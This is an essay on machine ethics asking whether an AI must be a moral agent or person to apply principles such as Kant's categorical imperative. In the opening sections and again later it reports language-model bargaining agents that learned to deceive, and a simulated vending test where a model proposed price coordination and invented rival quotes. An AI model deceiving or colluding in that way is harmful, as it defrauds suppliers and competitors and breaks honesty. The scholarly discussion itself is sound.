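# Whether an AI system must be a moral agent or a person to apply ethical principles

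## The question and the terms it depends on

Machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, studies how to build machines that behave acceptably towards people. A program can sort actions into permitted and forbidden and then act on the result. One standing dispute in the field is whether the program must also be a moral agent, or even a person, to count as applying an ethical principle. The alternative is that it can apply one as an impersonal cause, a system that brings things about and that engineers can predict and correct, but to which nobody imputes a deed. The dispute is sharpest over the categorical imperative, the supreme moral principle that the German philosopher Immanuel Kant set out in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* in 1785, because Kant addressed it to rational beings with a will.

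### A refused promise

Suppose a manufacturer buys its parts through a purchasing agent, a program that runs on a large language model and writes to suppliers and places orders without a person approving each step. The firm is short of cash, so a manager tells the agent to promise a valve supplier €40,000 within thirty days, and adds that the firm will never pay. The agent sends the supplier nothing. It tells the manager that the promise would be false, but that it can ask the supplier for more time to pay.

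The case is fictional, but firms already use software for this kind of work. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts. *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, covers seven physical vending machines whose language-model agents decide what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use.

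The refusal is the least certain part of the story. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training language-model agents to maximise their own gain in bargaining made them deceive more, even though the training did not reward deception itself and it penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. A purchasing agent that a firm has trained to get good prices might well send the false promise.

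### What "applying a principle" can mean

Whether the purchasing agent applied a principle against lying promises depends on the verb.

In the weakest sense, a system applies a principle when it classifies an act as falling under that principle. For example, given the manager's instruction, it outputs the label "deceptive promise, forbidden". A classifier that cannot send or withhold anything can do this, and a tester can check its labels against those of competent people.

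A stronger claim is that the principle governs what the system does, so that the ban on deceit affects the outcome. The agent would have sent the message if the payment date had been honest, and would still have held it back if the manager had worded the same deceit more politely. A tester can check for this by changing one feature of the case at a time and observing the behaviour. The principle can govern the system as a whole no matter who put it there, and even if it sits outside the model, as with a separate filter that blocks false promises.

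In the strongest sense, applying a principle requires the system to adopt it as its own reason. The agent holds the message back because the promise would be wrong, and this is the agent's own reason rather than its developers' reason for building it that way. There is no agreed test for this, and the same refusal could come from training that penalised messages of a certain kind.

Kant's example of a prudent merchant shows the difference between the last two senses. The merchant charges everyone the same fixed price, including children. He follows a rule of honest pricing, but he does so for his own advantage. Kant therefore denies that he acts from duty, which would mean doing the right thing because it is right.

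An AI system can classify an act correctly without that classification controlling its behaviour, as happened in a recent Andon Labs simulation. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how three models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 at one point identified price-fixing as a possible breach of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, but later moved towards similar coordination by proposing to split products or set price floors. It also invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers, which closely resembles making a false promise. The limit Opus 5 identified was a legal one, and its earlier judgement may not have carried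 over to the later episode.

That alone does not rule out the model being a moral agent, because people can also adopt a principle and fail to act on it. According to Kant, when we do wrong we still recognise the moral law but make an exception for ourselves, perhaps "only for this once".

Much of the disagreement about whether machines can apply ethical principles comes from people using "apply" differently. An engineer who reports that a model applies a rule against deception usually means that the rule governs its outputs. A Kantian who denies that any machine can apply the moral law usually means that no machine adopts the law as its reason for acting. Both claims could be true of the purchasing agent.

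### Agents, patients and persons

A *moral agent* is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. In software, "agent" means only a program that takes steps towards a goal on its own. A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong and to which they owe consideration for its own sake.

*Person* has a moral and a legal meaning. In the *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant defines a person as a subject whose actions can be imputed to him, and a thing as whatever is incapable of this. To impute a deed is to judge someone its author, and so open to praise or blame for it. Kant draws the same distinction in the *Groundwork*, where rational beings are persons, whom nobody may use merely as means, and beings without reason are things, which have only relative worth. In *Kantian Ethics, Animals, and the Law*, Korsgaard explains that a thing in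 this sense is, from a practical point of view, an instrument with at most a derivative value. A *legal person* is an entity that the law allows to hold rights and duties, whatever its moral standing.

These four terms overlap in an ordinary adult, which is why people slide between them. They come apart elsewhere.

| Pair | Where they come apart |
|---|---|
| Moral agent, moral patient | An infant: others can wrong it, but it is not responsible for what it does |
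| Moral agent, legal person | An infant again: it can own property, but it cannot yet act for moral reasons |
| Moral patient, moral person | A dog, if people can wrong a dog: nobody imputes deeds to it |
| Moral patient, legal person | A company: it holds rights and debts, but people owe consideration to its staff and owners, not to the company for its own sake |
| Moral person, legal person | An enslaved adult: the author of her deeds, to whom the law denies rights |
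| Moral agent, moral person | No agreed example; a machine that was responsible for its acts, yet that people could use merely as a means without wronging it, would be one |

The infant also poses a problem for Kant's term "person", which combines two conditions, being the author of one's deeds and being an end in oneself. Nobody holds a newborn responsible for its deeds, yet few people would accept using one merely as a means.

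*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attempts to build ethical machines, cites the philosopher Kenneth Himma's definition of a moral agent as one that can choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in the standard cases. On this definition, an agent must be able to apply moral rules to count as a moral agent. The disputed claim is the converse, that something must be a moral agent to apply moral rules, and it does not follow from Himma's definition.

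### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the American philosopher James Moor, gives the usual classification of the cases between a tool and a morally responsible adult.

*Ethical-impact agents* have morally significant effects, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. Moor's more serious example is the robot camel jockey in Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders.

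*Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. For example, a cash machine must pay out the right sum, and a cockpit device warns the pilot when the ground or another aircraft is too close, but neither represents a moral principle.

*Explicit ethical agents* represent ethical principles and use them to decide what to do, including when the principles conflict. In 2009, the only examples Moor could give were fictional, such as Isaac Asimov's robots with their three built-in laws. Engineers have since begun work on such machines. Tolmeijer and colleagues collected 49 papers describing 48 machines with an explicit sensitivity to ethical variables, some of them built and others only specified in enough detail to build.

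*Full ethical agents* make and justify ethical judgements as ordinary adults do. They have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Moor knows of no machine in this class. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *How ethical is your ethical robot*, warns that the four kinds are not evenly spaced, with a "huge gulf" between explicit and full ethical agents.

The purchasing agent is at least an ethical-impact agent, since a supplier could lose €40,000. If a separate filter stopped the message, the agent is an implicit ethical agent. It is an explicit ethical agent only if the model represents some principle about promises and uses it to choose. Its message to the manager is not enough to show this, because a model can produce a good justification that did not affect its choice.

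Moor describes explicit ethical agents as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". This resembles Kant's idea of acting from duty but is a weaker claim, because Moor reserves consciousness and free will for full ethical agents. For an explicit ethical agent, acting "from ethics" only has to mean that the principle governs the choice. Moor also treats "full ethical agent" and "person" as the same thing, which rules out the possibility in the last row of the table.

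Others doubt that "agent" is the right word. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent, and that one can dispute whether an autopilot is an agent of any kind. Wandmacher (2016) argues in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* that Moor's weaker ethical agents are not agents. If so, the term "explicit ethical agent" still usefully classifies machines by how they work, but it implies nothing about their moral standing.

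### Maxims and the two formulas

Kant distinguishes hypothetical imperatives from categorical ones. A hypothetical imperative applies to people only if they want a particular result, as in "keep your promises, or you will lose your credit." A categorical imperative applies whatever they want. A manager who decides against making a false promise only because the supplier might find out is following a hypothetical imperative.

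The categorical imperative tests a *maxim*, the principle on which a person acts. A maxim states what the person does and for what purpose, usually with the circumstances that prompt it. The manager's maxim might be: "When the firm is short of cash, I will promise a payment that I know will never come, in order to get the goods." Outward behaviour therefore doesn't determine the maxim. A clerk who sent the same email believing that the money would arrive would be acting on a different, innocent maxim. Kant also distinguishes the maxim, on which the subject acts, from the law, on which it ought to act. The manager plainly has a maxim, but it is much harder to say whether the purchasing agent has one, either for sending the message or for withholding it.

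The formula of universal law allows people to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will as a law for everyone. Kant's own example closely resembles the purchasing case. A man in distress borrows money on a promise to repay that he knows he will break. To test his maxim, he imagines everyone in distress acting on it. Nobody would then believe such promises or lend money on them, so his false promise could not get him the money, and he cannot will both the maxim and the law. The same reasoning rules out the manager's plan, since a supplier who expected every buyer short of cash to lie about payment would ship nothing on credit. Programmers have since written formal versions of this test.

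Under the formula of humanity, people must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". Because of the word "merely", honest trade does not violate the formula, even though every buyer uses a supplier as a means to get valves. The false promise does violate it, because the supplier cannot share the purpose behind it. A supplier who believes that payment will come cannot also agree to hand over goods for a payment that never will.

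### Two answers to test

One answer is that the principle presupposes a rational subject. Kant writes that duty must hold for all rational beings, "for only to them can an imperative apply at all". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* puts the link more strongly, saying that the categorical imperative is "none other than the law of an autonomous will", a will that makes the law that binds it. On this view the purchasing agent has no maxim to test, and "refusal" is a figurative term for a message not being sent. The people who built and run the agent use it to apply the principle, much as someone who fits a lock uses it to apply a rule against theft.

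The rival answer is that people may treat the system as an impersonal cause and use principles to guide it from outside. Much of the case for this comes from Moor, who points out that a chess program plays well without consciousness or free will because it receives the right information and processes it properly. He sees no reason why ethical decisions should differ. Robots that are not full ethical agents could still be "causally responsible" for what they do, and engineers could repair or reprogram them when they go wrong. Even Kant concedes that the good effects of an action could come about through other causes, without a rational will, though they would then lack moral worth.

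The two answers conflict less directly than they seem to, because "apply" has two senses. Kant's remark is about which beings an imperative applies to, in the sense of binding them. It leaves open who or what can apply the imperative, in the sense of working out what it forbids. Tax software, for example, can calculate what a taxpayer owes without owing tax itself. Those who hold that only a rational subject can apply ethical principles therefore have to show that the moral case is different, for instance because no calculation can replace asking what one can will.

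Those who treat the system as an impersonal cause must instead show that its conduct would be reliable. Kant warns that conformity to the moral law without the right motive is "contingent and precarious", since a non-moral motive will produce lawful actions now and then but unlawful ones more often. The bargaining agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* fit this warning, because their deception came from pursuing gain alone. Yet the paper recommends reward shaping, honesty constraints and training against deception before anyone deploys such negotiators, and all three work on the system from outside.

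## What Kant's texts require of a being that applies the categorical imperative

Kant wrote about clockwork figures, but never about a machine that could read an instruction and refuse it. Readers must infer what he would require of such a machine from passages about human beings, animals and God, mainly in four books published between 1785 and 1797. Some passages concern what a being must be like for the moral law to bind it. Others concern obeying the law for the right reason, and one gives a rule for finding out what the law forbids. A machine could meet some of these requirements and fail others.

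### The *Groundwork*: duty, will and freedom

Kant's easy case is the merchant who keeps a fixed price because it is profitable. A harder case is the person so sympathetic that he helps others simply because their happiness pleases him. Kant says such help conforms to duty and deserves praise but lacks "true moral worth". He then imagines that this person loses his sympathy through grief and goes on helping solely from duty. Kant holds that the help has moral worth only after this change.

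An act can therefore be unselfish and still not come from duty, because Kant requires a particular motive, which he calls respect for the law. This counts against the idea that an AI system would follow duty more purely than any human being because it has no interests of its own.

In Kant's example of the lying promise, someone who tells the truth out of worry has to estimate the possible consequences of a lie, while someone who is truthful from duty finds the reason in the idea of the act itself. Engineers could build the purchasing agent to follow either pattern, so that it either estimates the harm of losing the valve supplier's trust or rejects every false promise regardless of that estimate. The second version would have the structure of truthfulness from duty, but an observer could confirm only that structure, not the motive. Kant concedes that motives are just as hard to confirm in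 people, since nobody can cite one certain example of an act from pure duty.

Kant defines a will as the capacity to act "in accordance with the representation of laws". Everything in nature works according to laws, but he thinks only a rational being has this capacity. A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity without any idea of it, whereas a person can have a principle in mind and derive an action from it. A program that stores a rule, looks it up and acts on the result seems to fit this definition. Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker reject this reading in *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a collection edited by Kim and Schönecker, because they think robots follow their rules blindly. That claim needs support, since Moor's explicit ethical agents represent their principles and use them to choose. Benossi and Bernecker rely on Kant's view that the will is practical reason, which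 both produces moral laws and applies them.

Kant uses the word "imperative" for the relation between an objective law and a will that does not necessarily follow it. God's will, which he calls holy, already agrees with the law, so "the ought is out of place here". An imperative therefore applies only to a being that has enough reason to recognise the law and also has desires that can conflict with it. A machine that could not break a moral rule would likewise not face that rule as an imperative.

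The last requirement in the *Groundwork* is freedom. Kant argues that a being that can act only under the idea of its own freedom is, for practical purposes, really free, and that every rational being with a will must act under this idea. His argument applies to judging as well as acting, because a being cannot reason while knowingly taking its verdicts from elsewhere. It would then attribute them to an impulse and not to reason. To meet this requirement, a being must regard its judgements as its own work, and others cannot do this for it.

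### The turnspit and the rule for judging actions

Three years later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant attacked philosophers who call an action free as long as its causes lie inside the agent. A turnspit, the device that rotated roasting meat, also moves by itself once someone has wound it up. Kant thought it made no difference whether springs or ideas drove the mechanism. Gottfried Leibniz had described the soul as a spiritual automaton, and Kant replied that such a soul would have no more freedom than a turnspit.

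A few pages later, Kant mentions Jacques de Vaucanson, a French inventor whose automata included a mechanical flute player. If God were the ultimate cause of everything people do, people would be Vaucanson automata. Self-consciousness would make them thinking automata, but their sense of acting spontaneously would be an illusion, because an "alien hand" would be directing them. This is the closest Kant comes to discussing artificial intelligence, and it rules out equating the engineer's sense of autonomy with his own. Benossi and Bernecker explain that AI researchers call a robot autonomous when it can learn from what it perceives and does not depend entirely on what its designers told it. For Kant, a will is autonomous when it is bound only by laws it gives itself. Benossi and Bernecker conclude that a moral law in a robot would still come from an alien hand, whether a programmer wrote it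 in or the robot learned it from data.

That conclusion does not follow merely because a machine has a maker and causal laws determine what it does. Kant thinks that causal laws also determine human actions, as events in time. He writes that if we had complete insight into someone's character and circumstances, we could predict that person's conduct as surely as an eclipse and still maintain that the person was free. He also reconciles human freedom with having a maker. Fedotova (2023) explains in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent* that, for Kant, God creates human beings as things in themselves, outside the order of time, but does not cause their deeds.

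Kant holds that people are distinctive because they are conscious of the moral law as binding them. He calls this consciousness a "fact of reason", meaning that nobody can derive it from anything more basic, and he infers from it that people are free to do what the law demands. Each person knows this from their own case, but nobody has a comparable reason to attribute freedom to a program. Kant's texts therefore give no ground for calling a machine free, though they do not prove that no machine could be.

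The same book contains Kant's rule for judging actions. He needs one because it is not obvious how to compare the moral law, which is an idea of reason, with actions, which are events in the natural world. He uses a law of nature as a model for the moral law. The person asks whether they could regard the proposed action as possible through their own will if it happened by a law of nature in a world that included them. For instance, someone tempted to deceive others for gain imagines belonging to an order of things in which everyone deceived others whenever they would gain from it.

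Kant then notes that everybody knows that if they secretly deceive someone, the rest of the world will not start deceiving as a result. The imagined law therefore serves only to assess the maxim and does not move the will. This matters for machines because Kant himself separates the procedure that tests a maxim from the motive for obeying the result.

### Persons, moral feeling and a very clever being

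In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant distinguishes two kinds of personality. Psychological personality is the ability to be conscious of oneself as the same being at different times. Moral personality is the freedom of a rational being under moral laws, and only this makes someone a person to whom others can impute deeds. An AI purchasing agent that kept an accurate record of its past orders, and referred to them as its own, might come close to having psychological personality. But keeping the record of an order would not make the agent its author in Kant's sense, because he defines an author as a free cause.

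Kant also holds that being under an obligation requires certain feelings. In the introduction to the book's second part, also known in English as *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, he lists moral feeling, conscience, love of human beings and respect for oneself. Moral feeling is the pleasure or displeasure we get from being aware that our action agrees or conflicts with duty, and Kant says that someone with none at all would be "morally dead". He argues that nobody can have a duty to acquire these feelings, because a being without them could not be under a duty. People can only cultivate the feelings they already have.

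In a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), translated by Thomas Abbott in *Critique of Practical Reason and Other Works on the Theory of Ethics*, Kant separates intelligence from morality. He writes that a being may have reason and still be unable to choose a maxim merely because it is fit to be a universal law. Even the most rational being in the world might need incentives from its inclinations. It could calculate brilliantly how to satisfy as many inclinations as possible without ever suspecting that an absolute moral law exists. Kant adds that if the law were not given within us, no amount of clever reasoning would produce it.

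On this view, making a machine more intelligent would not make it moral. But the footnote does not cover a machine that learns about the moral law from others. The categorical imperative appears many times in the human writing used to train a language model, so the model almost certainly "suspects" the law in the sense that it can state it. Kant's point about motivation still applies, because a model that can state the law is not necessarily motivated by it.

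### Judging a maxim and willing one

These passages describe both judging a maxim, which means working out whether it could hold as a universal law, and willing it, which means adopting it as the principle of one's own action. Willing needs a subject on any reading of Kant, because the maxim has to belong to someone. Most of Kant's requirements, including freedom, respect for the law and moral feeling, concern willing.

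Judging is different because people often assess maxims they don't intend to act on. A student can explain in an exam why the false promise fails Kant's test without intending to make one. The result also does not depend on who applies the test. Ulgen (2017), in *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, points out that rules which pass it must be "public and shareable", with other people's reasoning counting as much as one's own. If the student and the teacher disagree about the false promise, one of them has made a mistake. A program that reached the right answer would be right for the same reasons as the student.

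One obstacle to a program applying the categorical imperative is that the test refers to what "you" can will. This causes little trouble with the false promise, where the contradiction follows from how promising and lending work. It matters more for a maxim of never helping anyone. A world without help is conceivable, but Kant rejects the maxim because a rational being will at some point need help and cannot will to be without it. Someone has to supply this premise about rational beings, but a program can then use it without being a rational being itself.

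The need for judgement is another obstacle to applying principles. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant argues that if people needed a rule for applying each rule, they would need a further rule for applying that one, and so on without end. At some point they must simply see that the case falls under the rule. He calls this ability the power of judgement, a talent that people can practise but that nobody can teach. In his own chapter of the collection, Schönecker sets out the argument that computers can never judge because they have only rules. He declines to defend it, because what feels like a sudden insight might be a quick, unconscious weighing that does follow rules. The argument also fits a program with hand-written instructions for every case better than it fits a model trained on millions of examples, because such training is at least superficially more like practice than like teaching.

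Fedotova draws on the Kant scholar Barbara Herman, who argues that an agent needs some moral understanding before using the categorical imperative. The agent has to notice, for example, that a message about payment dates is a promise and that honesty is at stake. Herman thinks that people acquire this understanding through upbringing, as rules about which features of a situation matter morally. Fedotova objects that the awareness must come from within, or the will would depend on outside influence and lose its autonomy. Her objection concerns the will. If the question is only whether a system can pick out the morally relevant features of a case, Herman's account is more favorable to machines, because it treats this skill as a product of training.

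The *Groundwork*'s remark about freedom is the best reason to think that judging requires a subject. If reason must regard its verdicts as its own work, then a process that merely outputs "forbidden" has not judged anything in Kant's full sense. But its verdict about a maxim can still be correct, and a subject is needed only to take that verdict as a reason to act. Someone can therefore use Kant's test without attributing agency to the machine, provided that people take responsibility for acting on the verdict.

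### Arguments that no machine qualifies

Most scholars who ask whether a machine could be a Kantian moral agent answer no, mostly for reasons that concern willing. In *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Manna and Nath (2021) put AI systems in roughly the position of Kant's honest merchant. Programmers choose the commands to please users, so even when the results are good, the system acts in conformity with duty and not from it. They also argue that the categorical imperative stops being categorical once someone encodes it, because the machine then uses it as a means to a goal.

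Part of this last argument fails because it rests on the "if-then" form of a program's rules. An imperative is hypothetical if it depends on what someone wants, whatever its grammar, so "if you have made a promise, keep it" can be categorical. The argument is stronger as a claim that the machine has the rule because somebody wanted it to. Even so, a motive for teaching a rule need not become the learner's motive for following it. Parents may teach a child honesty because they want a quiet life, and the child may still grow up to be honest from duty.

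Manna and Nath also hold that AI systems cannot go beyond their programming and so lack freedom and choice. Trained models have made that premise harder to defend in its simple form. Bargaining agents whose training rewarded gain learned to deceive, though no programmer had written that behaviour. For Kant, this would not show that the agents were free, since behaviour that surprises an engineer can have causes as mechanical as the turnspit's. Manna and Nath could therefore drop the point about programming and keep their conclusion.

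In *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023) dispute the philosopher Thomas Powers's suggestion that machines might suit Kantian ethics because they have no weakness of will. They reply that moral reasoning in Kant involves a struggle between inclination and the moral law. They argue that an AI system has no inclinations to overcome, so it never chooses the law over them, and that without this choice it has neither a will nor autonomy.

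The holy will is a problem for this argument because it has no temptations to overcome, yet Kant calls it absolutely good. Temptation is thus a condition for facing an imperative, but not for having a will. Machines may also face conflict. Benossi and Bernecker observe that a self-driving car's rule protecting human life can clash with a lower-level rule favouring comfort. They do not think this makes the car a moral agent, because it would still lack the autonomy to make the law valid for itself, and they see no way to build that in.

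Schönecker considers the argument from freedom conclusive but obvious, and develops one from feeling instead. He starts from Kant's claim that "What I immediately recognize as a law for me, I recognize with respect". On his reading, people work out *what* the law requires by reasoning about universal laws, but they grasp *that* they must obey it only through the feeling of respect, which therefore does more than motivate people who already know their duty. Computers have no feelings, he argues, so they cannot understand the categorical imperative as an imperative, and practical reason cannot be artificial.

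The argument depends on a disputed reading of Kant and on a claim about machines. In the same footnote, Kant describes respect as the effect of the law on the subject. Someone could accept this and hold that reason first recognises the law's authority and the feeling follows. A being without feelings would then lack the motive humans have, but might still recognise the law's authority. On machines, Schönecker concedes that a computer could conceivably develop feelings if minds evolved out of matter, though he thinks this very unlikely.

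The scholars also disagree about whether a lack of feeling rules out moral agency. Benossi and Bernecker point out that people may hold psychopaths responsible despite their impaired emotional lives, while babies have normal emotions and are not responsible. Fedotova replies that feeling can be necessary for moral agency without being sufficient, which is consistent with the example of babies. Psychopaths are a more serious counterexample, although Kant's moral feeling is narrower than emotional life in general. Someone might feel little for others and still feel uneasy about breaking a law they recognise.

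Bojanowski argues in *Is Perfect AI Angelic?* that AI systems built on deep neural networks are not like angels, which are perfectly rational and have no competing desires. Even a system whose every output matched the categorical imperative would not understand the reasons for its "actions". It would have learned from statistical patterns to do what people regard as universal, much as Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to respond to a signal. Bojanowski calls such systems "shmoral" agents, which have a substitute for morality. A holy being has no sense of obligation but, according to Bojanowski, still recognises the law as a norm, whereas a perfect AI system would only behave as the law requires.

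### Conformity without a moral motive

Schönecker allows that a computer can act according to duty, though only in a manner of speaking does it "act". Bojanowski denies this, because conforming to duty in Kant's sense requires an agent who is aware of the moral law, even when breaking it. Kant's merchant is such an agent, since he has a maxim and could have asked himself whether it was right. Bojanowski's is therefore the stricter reading of the *Groundwork*, where duty concerns maxims from the start. Schönecker's looser usage is closer to how people ordinarily assess a machine's output.

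Kant's account of law and justice requires less of an agent's motives. The *Metaphysics of Morals* divides duties into duties of virtue, which concern the ends that people adopt, and duties of right, which others may enforce. People meet their duties of right if their actions leave everyone else equally free under laws that hold for all. Someone who pays a debt only for fear of a lawsuit has fully met the legal obligation, although the motive still matters to that person's virtue.

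In "Rightful Machines", another chapter of the collection, Ava Thomas Wright proposes that engineers first build machines to comply with duties of right. These duties suit machines because public law defines them more precisely than ethics does. For example, a contract depends on outward criteria such as offer and acceptance, which a machine can check with less moral judgement than it would need to decide how much help a stranger deserves. Duties of right also avoid a dilemma about freedom: a machine that cannot choose its principles can only imitate ethical action, but imposing an ethical control system on a machine that can choose them would violate its freedom. Duties of right require no particular motive, so either kind of machine can comply with them, and since others may enforce them, the controls might not wrong even a free machine.

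Wright tests the proposal on two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a bystander could save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Wright argues that public law has already settled the man's right not to die for the sake of others, and that this takes priority over anyone's private view that five lives outweigh one. In the other, the trolley's driver must hit either five people or one, so the driver's legal duties conflict. Kant's theory requires legal duties to form a consistent system, and Wright concludes that a legitimate public authority must resolve the conflict, possibly in different ways in different places. A machine built according to this proposal would follow the law rather than its designers' ethical preferences.

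In many legal systems, obtaining goods on a promise one never intends to keep is fraud. If the purchasing agent makes no such promise, it does not violate the supplier's rights, whether or not it has any motive. But suppose the supplier is close to bankruptcy and the firm could easily pay early. The duty to help others, which is a duty of virtue, leaves room for judgement about whom to help and how much, and it requires someone to make other people's happiness their own end. Software can send the early payment, but on Kant's account the duty and any merit belong to the people who decided to help.

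Even duties of right pose a difficulty, because Kant's principle regulates how the choices of free beings fit together, and a machine may make no choices of that kind. Fedotova reads Kant as holding that a merely legal act still comes from a will, though one moved by a feeling such as fear rather than by the law itself. On this reading, AI can strictly speaking act neither morally nor legally. She departs from Kant by arguing that an AI system can still act legally because it carries the will of the human beings who made it. She concludes that its makers should build it to comply with laws that protect human freedom and rights, and should not try to give it a morality. She adds that a truly autonomous machine would have to be able to do wrong, which would defeat the purpose of building a moral one.

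Fedotova's solution keeps responsibility with people, but a system's behaviour can reflect more than one person's will. The manager wanted the valve supplier to receive a false promise. If the system refused because of how its developers trained it, they wanted the opposite, though they may never have heard of the manager or the supplier. Fedotova's account can attribute the refusal to the developers, but it has more trouble with behaviour that nobody intended, such as deceit that emerges from training for profit. She treats such behaviour as an error for people to correct, so the machine's legality depends on someone noticing the error in time.

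## Whether moral judgement needs consciousness, free will or commitment

Several recent philosophers have argued, without relying on Kant, that machines cannot be moral agents. Some argue that a moral agent must be conscious. They usually mean *phenomenal consciousness*, which a being has if there is something it is like for it to be in a certain state, such as pain. Others argue that a moral agent must act for the right reasons, or that its decisions must be its own in a way that a machine's cannot be.

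### Deliberation and understanding

Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts from two abilities that philosophers generally expect of a moral agent. His argument runs:

1. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to know right from wrong.
2. Both abilities presuppose consciousness.
3. A machine without consciousness therefore cannot be a moral agent.

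The conclusion is conditional, because a machine might one day be conscious. To choose freely, a being must at least be the direct cause of its own behaviour. Someone who flies into a rage because another person injected them with a drug has not chosen to. Knowing right from wrong requires a grasp of concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", some basic moral principles, and the ability to see which facts make a principle apply.

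Himma admits that these conditions do not mention consciousness, but he thinks they presuppose it. He argues that moral agents are accountable, and that it is irrational to praise or punish a being that cannot feel pride or shame.

*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) is the most detailed reply. Semler argues that none of the four capacities a moral agent needs (action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding) requires phenomenal consciousness. She does think a moral agent needs *access consciousness*, which a being could have without feeling anything. It means that the being's memory and reasoning can use the information it holds.

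She adopts the standard theory of action, which holds that an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. She argues that these states don't have to feel like anything. Someone who packs a passport for a trip to Zurich relies on the belief that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of longing.

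A critic could answer that these are states of conscious people, who could call the belief to mind if needed. Semler points out that the leading theories define belief by internal representation, patterns of behaviour or causal role, not by feeling.

Moral concepts are harder to separate from experience. Toddlers can act, but they are not moral agents because they lack such concepts. Semler takes having a concept to mean being able to use it accurately and flexibly. Anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that dogs are scary and cats are cute. A moral agent should also be able to tell moral rules from conventions. The concept of a promise may be richer for someone who has felt bound by one or has had one broken, but Semler denies that a being needs these experiences to have the concept.

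She says much the same about pain. When people think about someone else's pain, they use a third-person concept of it. They know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects behaviour. A being that knew all this but had never felt pain would lack part of the concept, but in her view it would know enough to work out its obligations.

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. He compares a being without moral emotions to a blind person who identifies colours with a device that measures the frequency of light. She can draw many correct conclusions about red, but he thinks she cannot grasp how colours connect with moods, because those connections depend on what the colours look like. Semler replies that the blind person can learn that blue calms people, and can learn why from neuroscience. It would also be strange to say that she has no concept of red.

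Semler analyses moral understanding using six abilities that the philosopher Alison Hills considers necessary for understanding why something is so. In the purchasing agent's case, a manager told it to promise a valve supplier money the firm would never pay. Someone who understands why that promise is wrong can follow another person's explanation and can explain it in their own words. They can conclude that the message is wrong when told that it would deceive the supplier, and can supply that reason when told that the message is wrong. They can also make both inferences in similar cases, such as a false delivery date.

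All six of Hills's abilities involve reasoning and using concepts in new situations, and Semler argues that none of them requires feeling. This doesn't prove her case, because Hills calls the abilities necessary, so a system could have all six and still lack something else that understanding requires. But anyone who thinks the missing element is consciousness has to say what consciousness adds.

Himma's remaining claim is about praise and blame. Semler grants that it would be pointless to praise an unconscious agent in order to please it, but she thinks the agent could still deserve praise, in the sense that it did the right thing because it was right. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that engineers should want military robots to interpret people's blame and respond to it, because the robots will sometimes make mistakes. This kind of blame can work even if the robot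 feels no shame, but it is closer to training a machine than to holding it responsible.

### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines such creatures giving to charity or betraying their friends without ever feeling compassion or guilt. She thinks algorithms already resemble them in a limited way, since they help to decide who gets a job or goes to jail and they feel nothing. Her argument concerns *sentience*, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain:

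1. A being can act for moral reasons only if it values something.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
3. Algorithms cannot feel pleasure or pain.
4. Algorithms therefore cannot act for moral reasons, and so they are not moral agents.

Suppose a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. According to Véliz, the person's difficulty is an instruction for the robot and not a reason, because the robot doesn't care about the person and doesn't know what aching arms feel like. She also doubts that a zombie responds to a reason when it steps off someone's foot after being told that it hurts.

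She therefore rejects Moor's distinction between explicit ethical agents, which use ethical principles to choose, and full ethical agents, which are also conscious. She thinks a machine would need sentience to identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately, so any explicit ethical agent would also be a full one.

Semler replies by dividing responsiveness to moral reasons into parts. If the shorter way home would injure a bystander, for example, a responsive agent notices the bystander, counts the injury as a reason against that route, and takes the longer one. It would have taken the shorter route if nobody had been in the way. She argues that an agent could do each of these things without feeling anything. Feelings help people notice moral problems and act quickly, but fear and self-interest also mislead them, and people can follow a moral argument even when they don't feel drawn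 to its conclusion.

The claim about valuing depends on a view of motivation that Véliz takes from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. Semler can accept that an agent also needs desires, because she thinks an unconscious agent could have desires without feeling them, such as a desire for other people to be well off. She adds that Kantians expect people to follow the moral law whatever they feel. Kant only partly supports her, since he also held that a being with no moral feeling could not be under a duty.

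Both philosophers discuss psychopaths. Véliz uses them to show that general intelligence is not enough for moral agency. Psychopaths can report what other people consider right and wrong, but they feel no remorse, and she does not regard them as full moral agents. Because psychopaths are sentient, she claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency. She adds that moral emotions such as compassion and guilt may be necessary too, and cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous.

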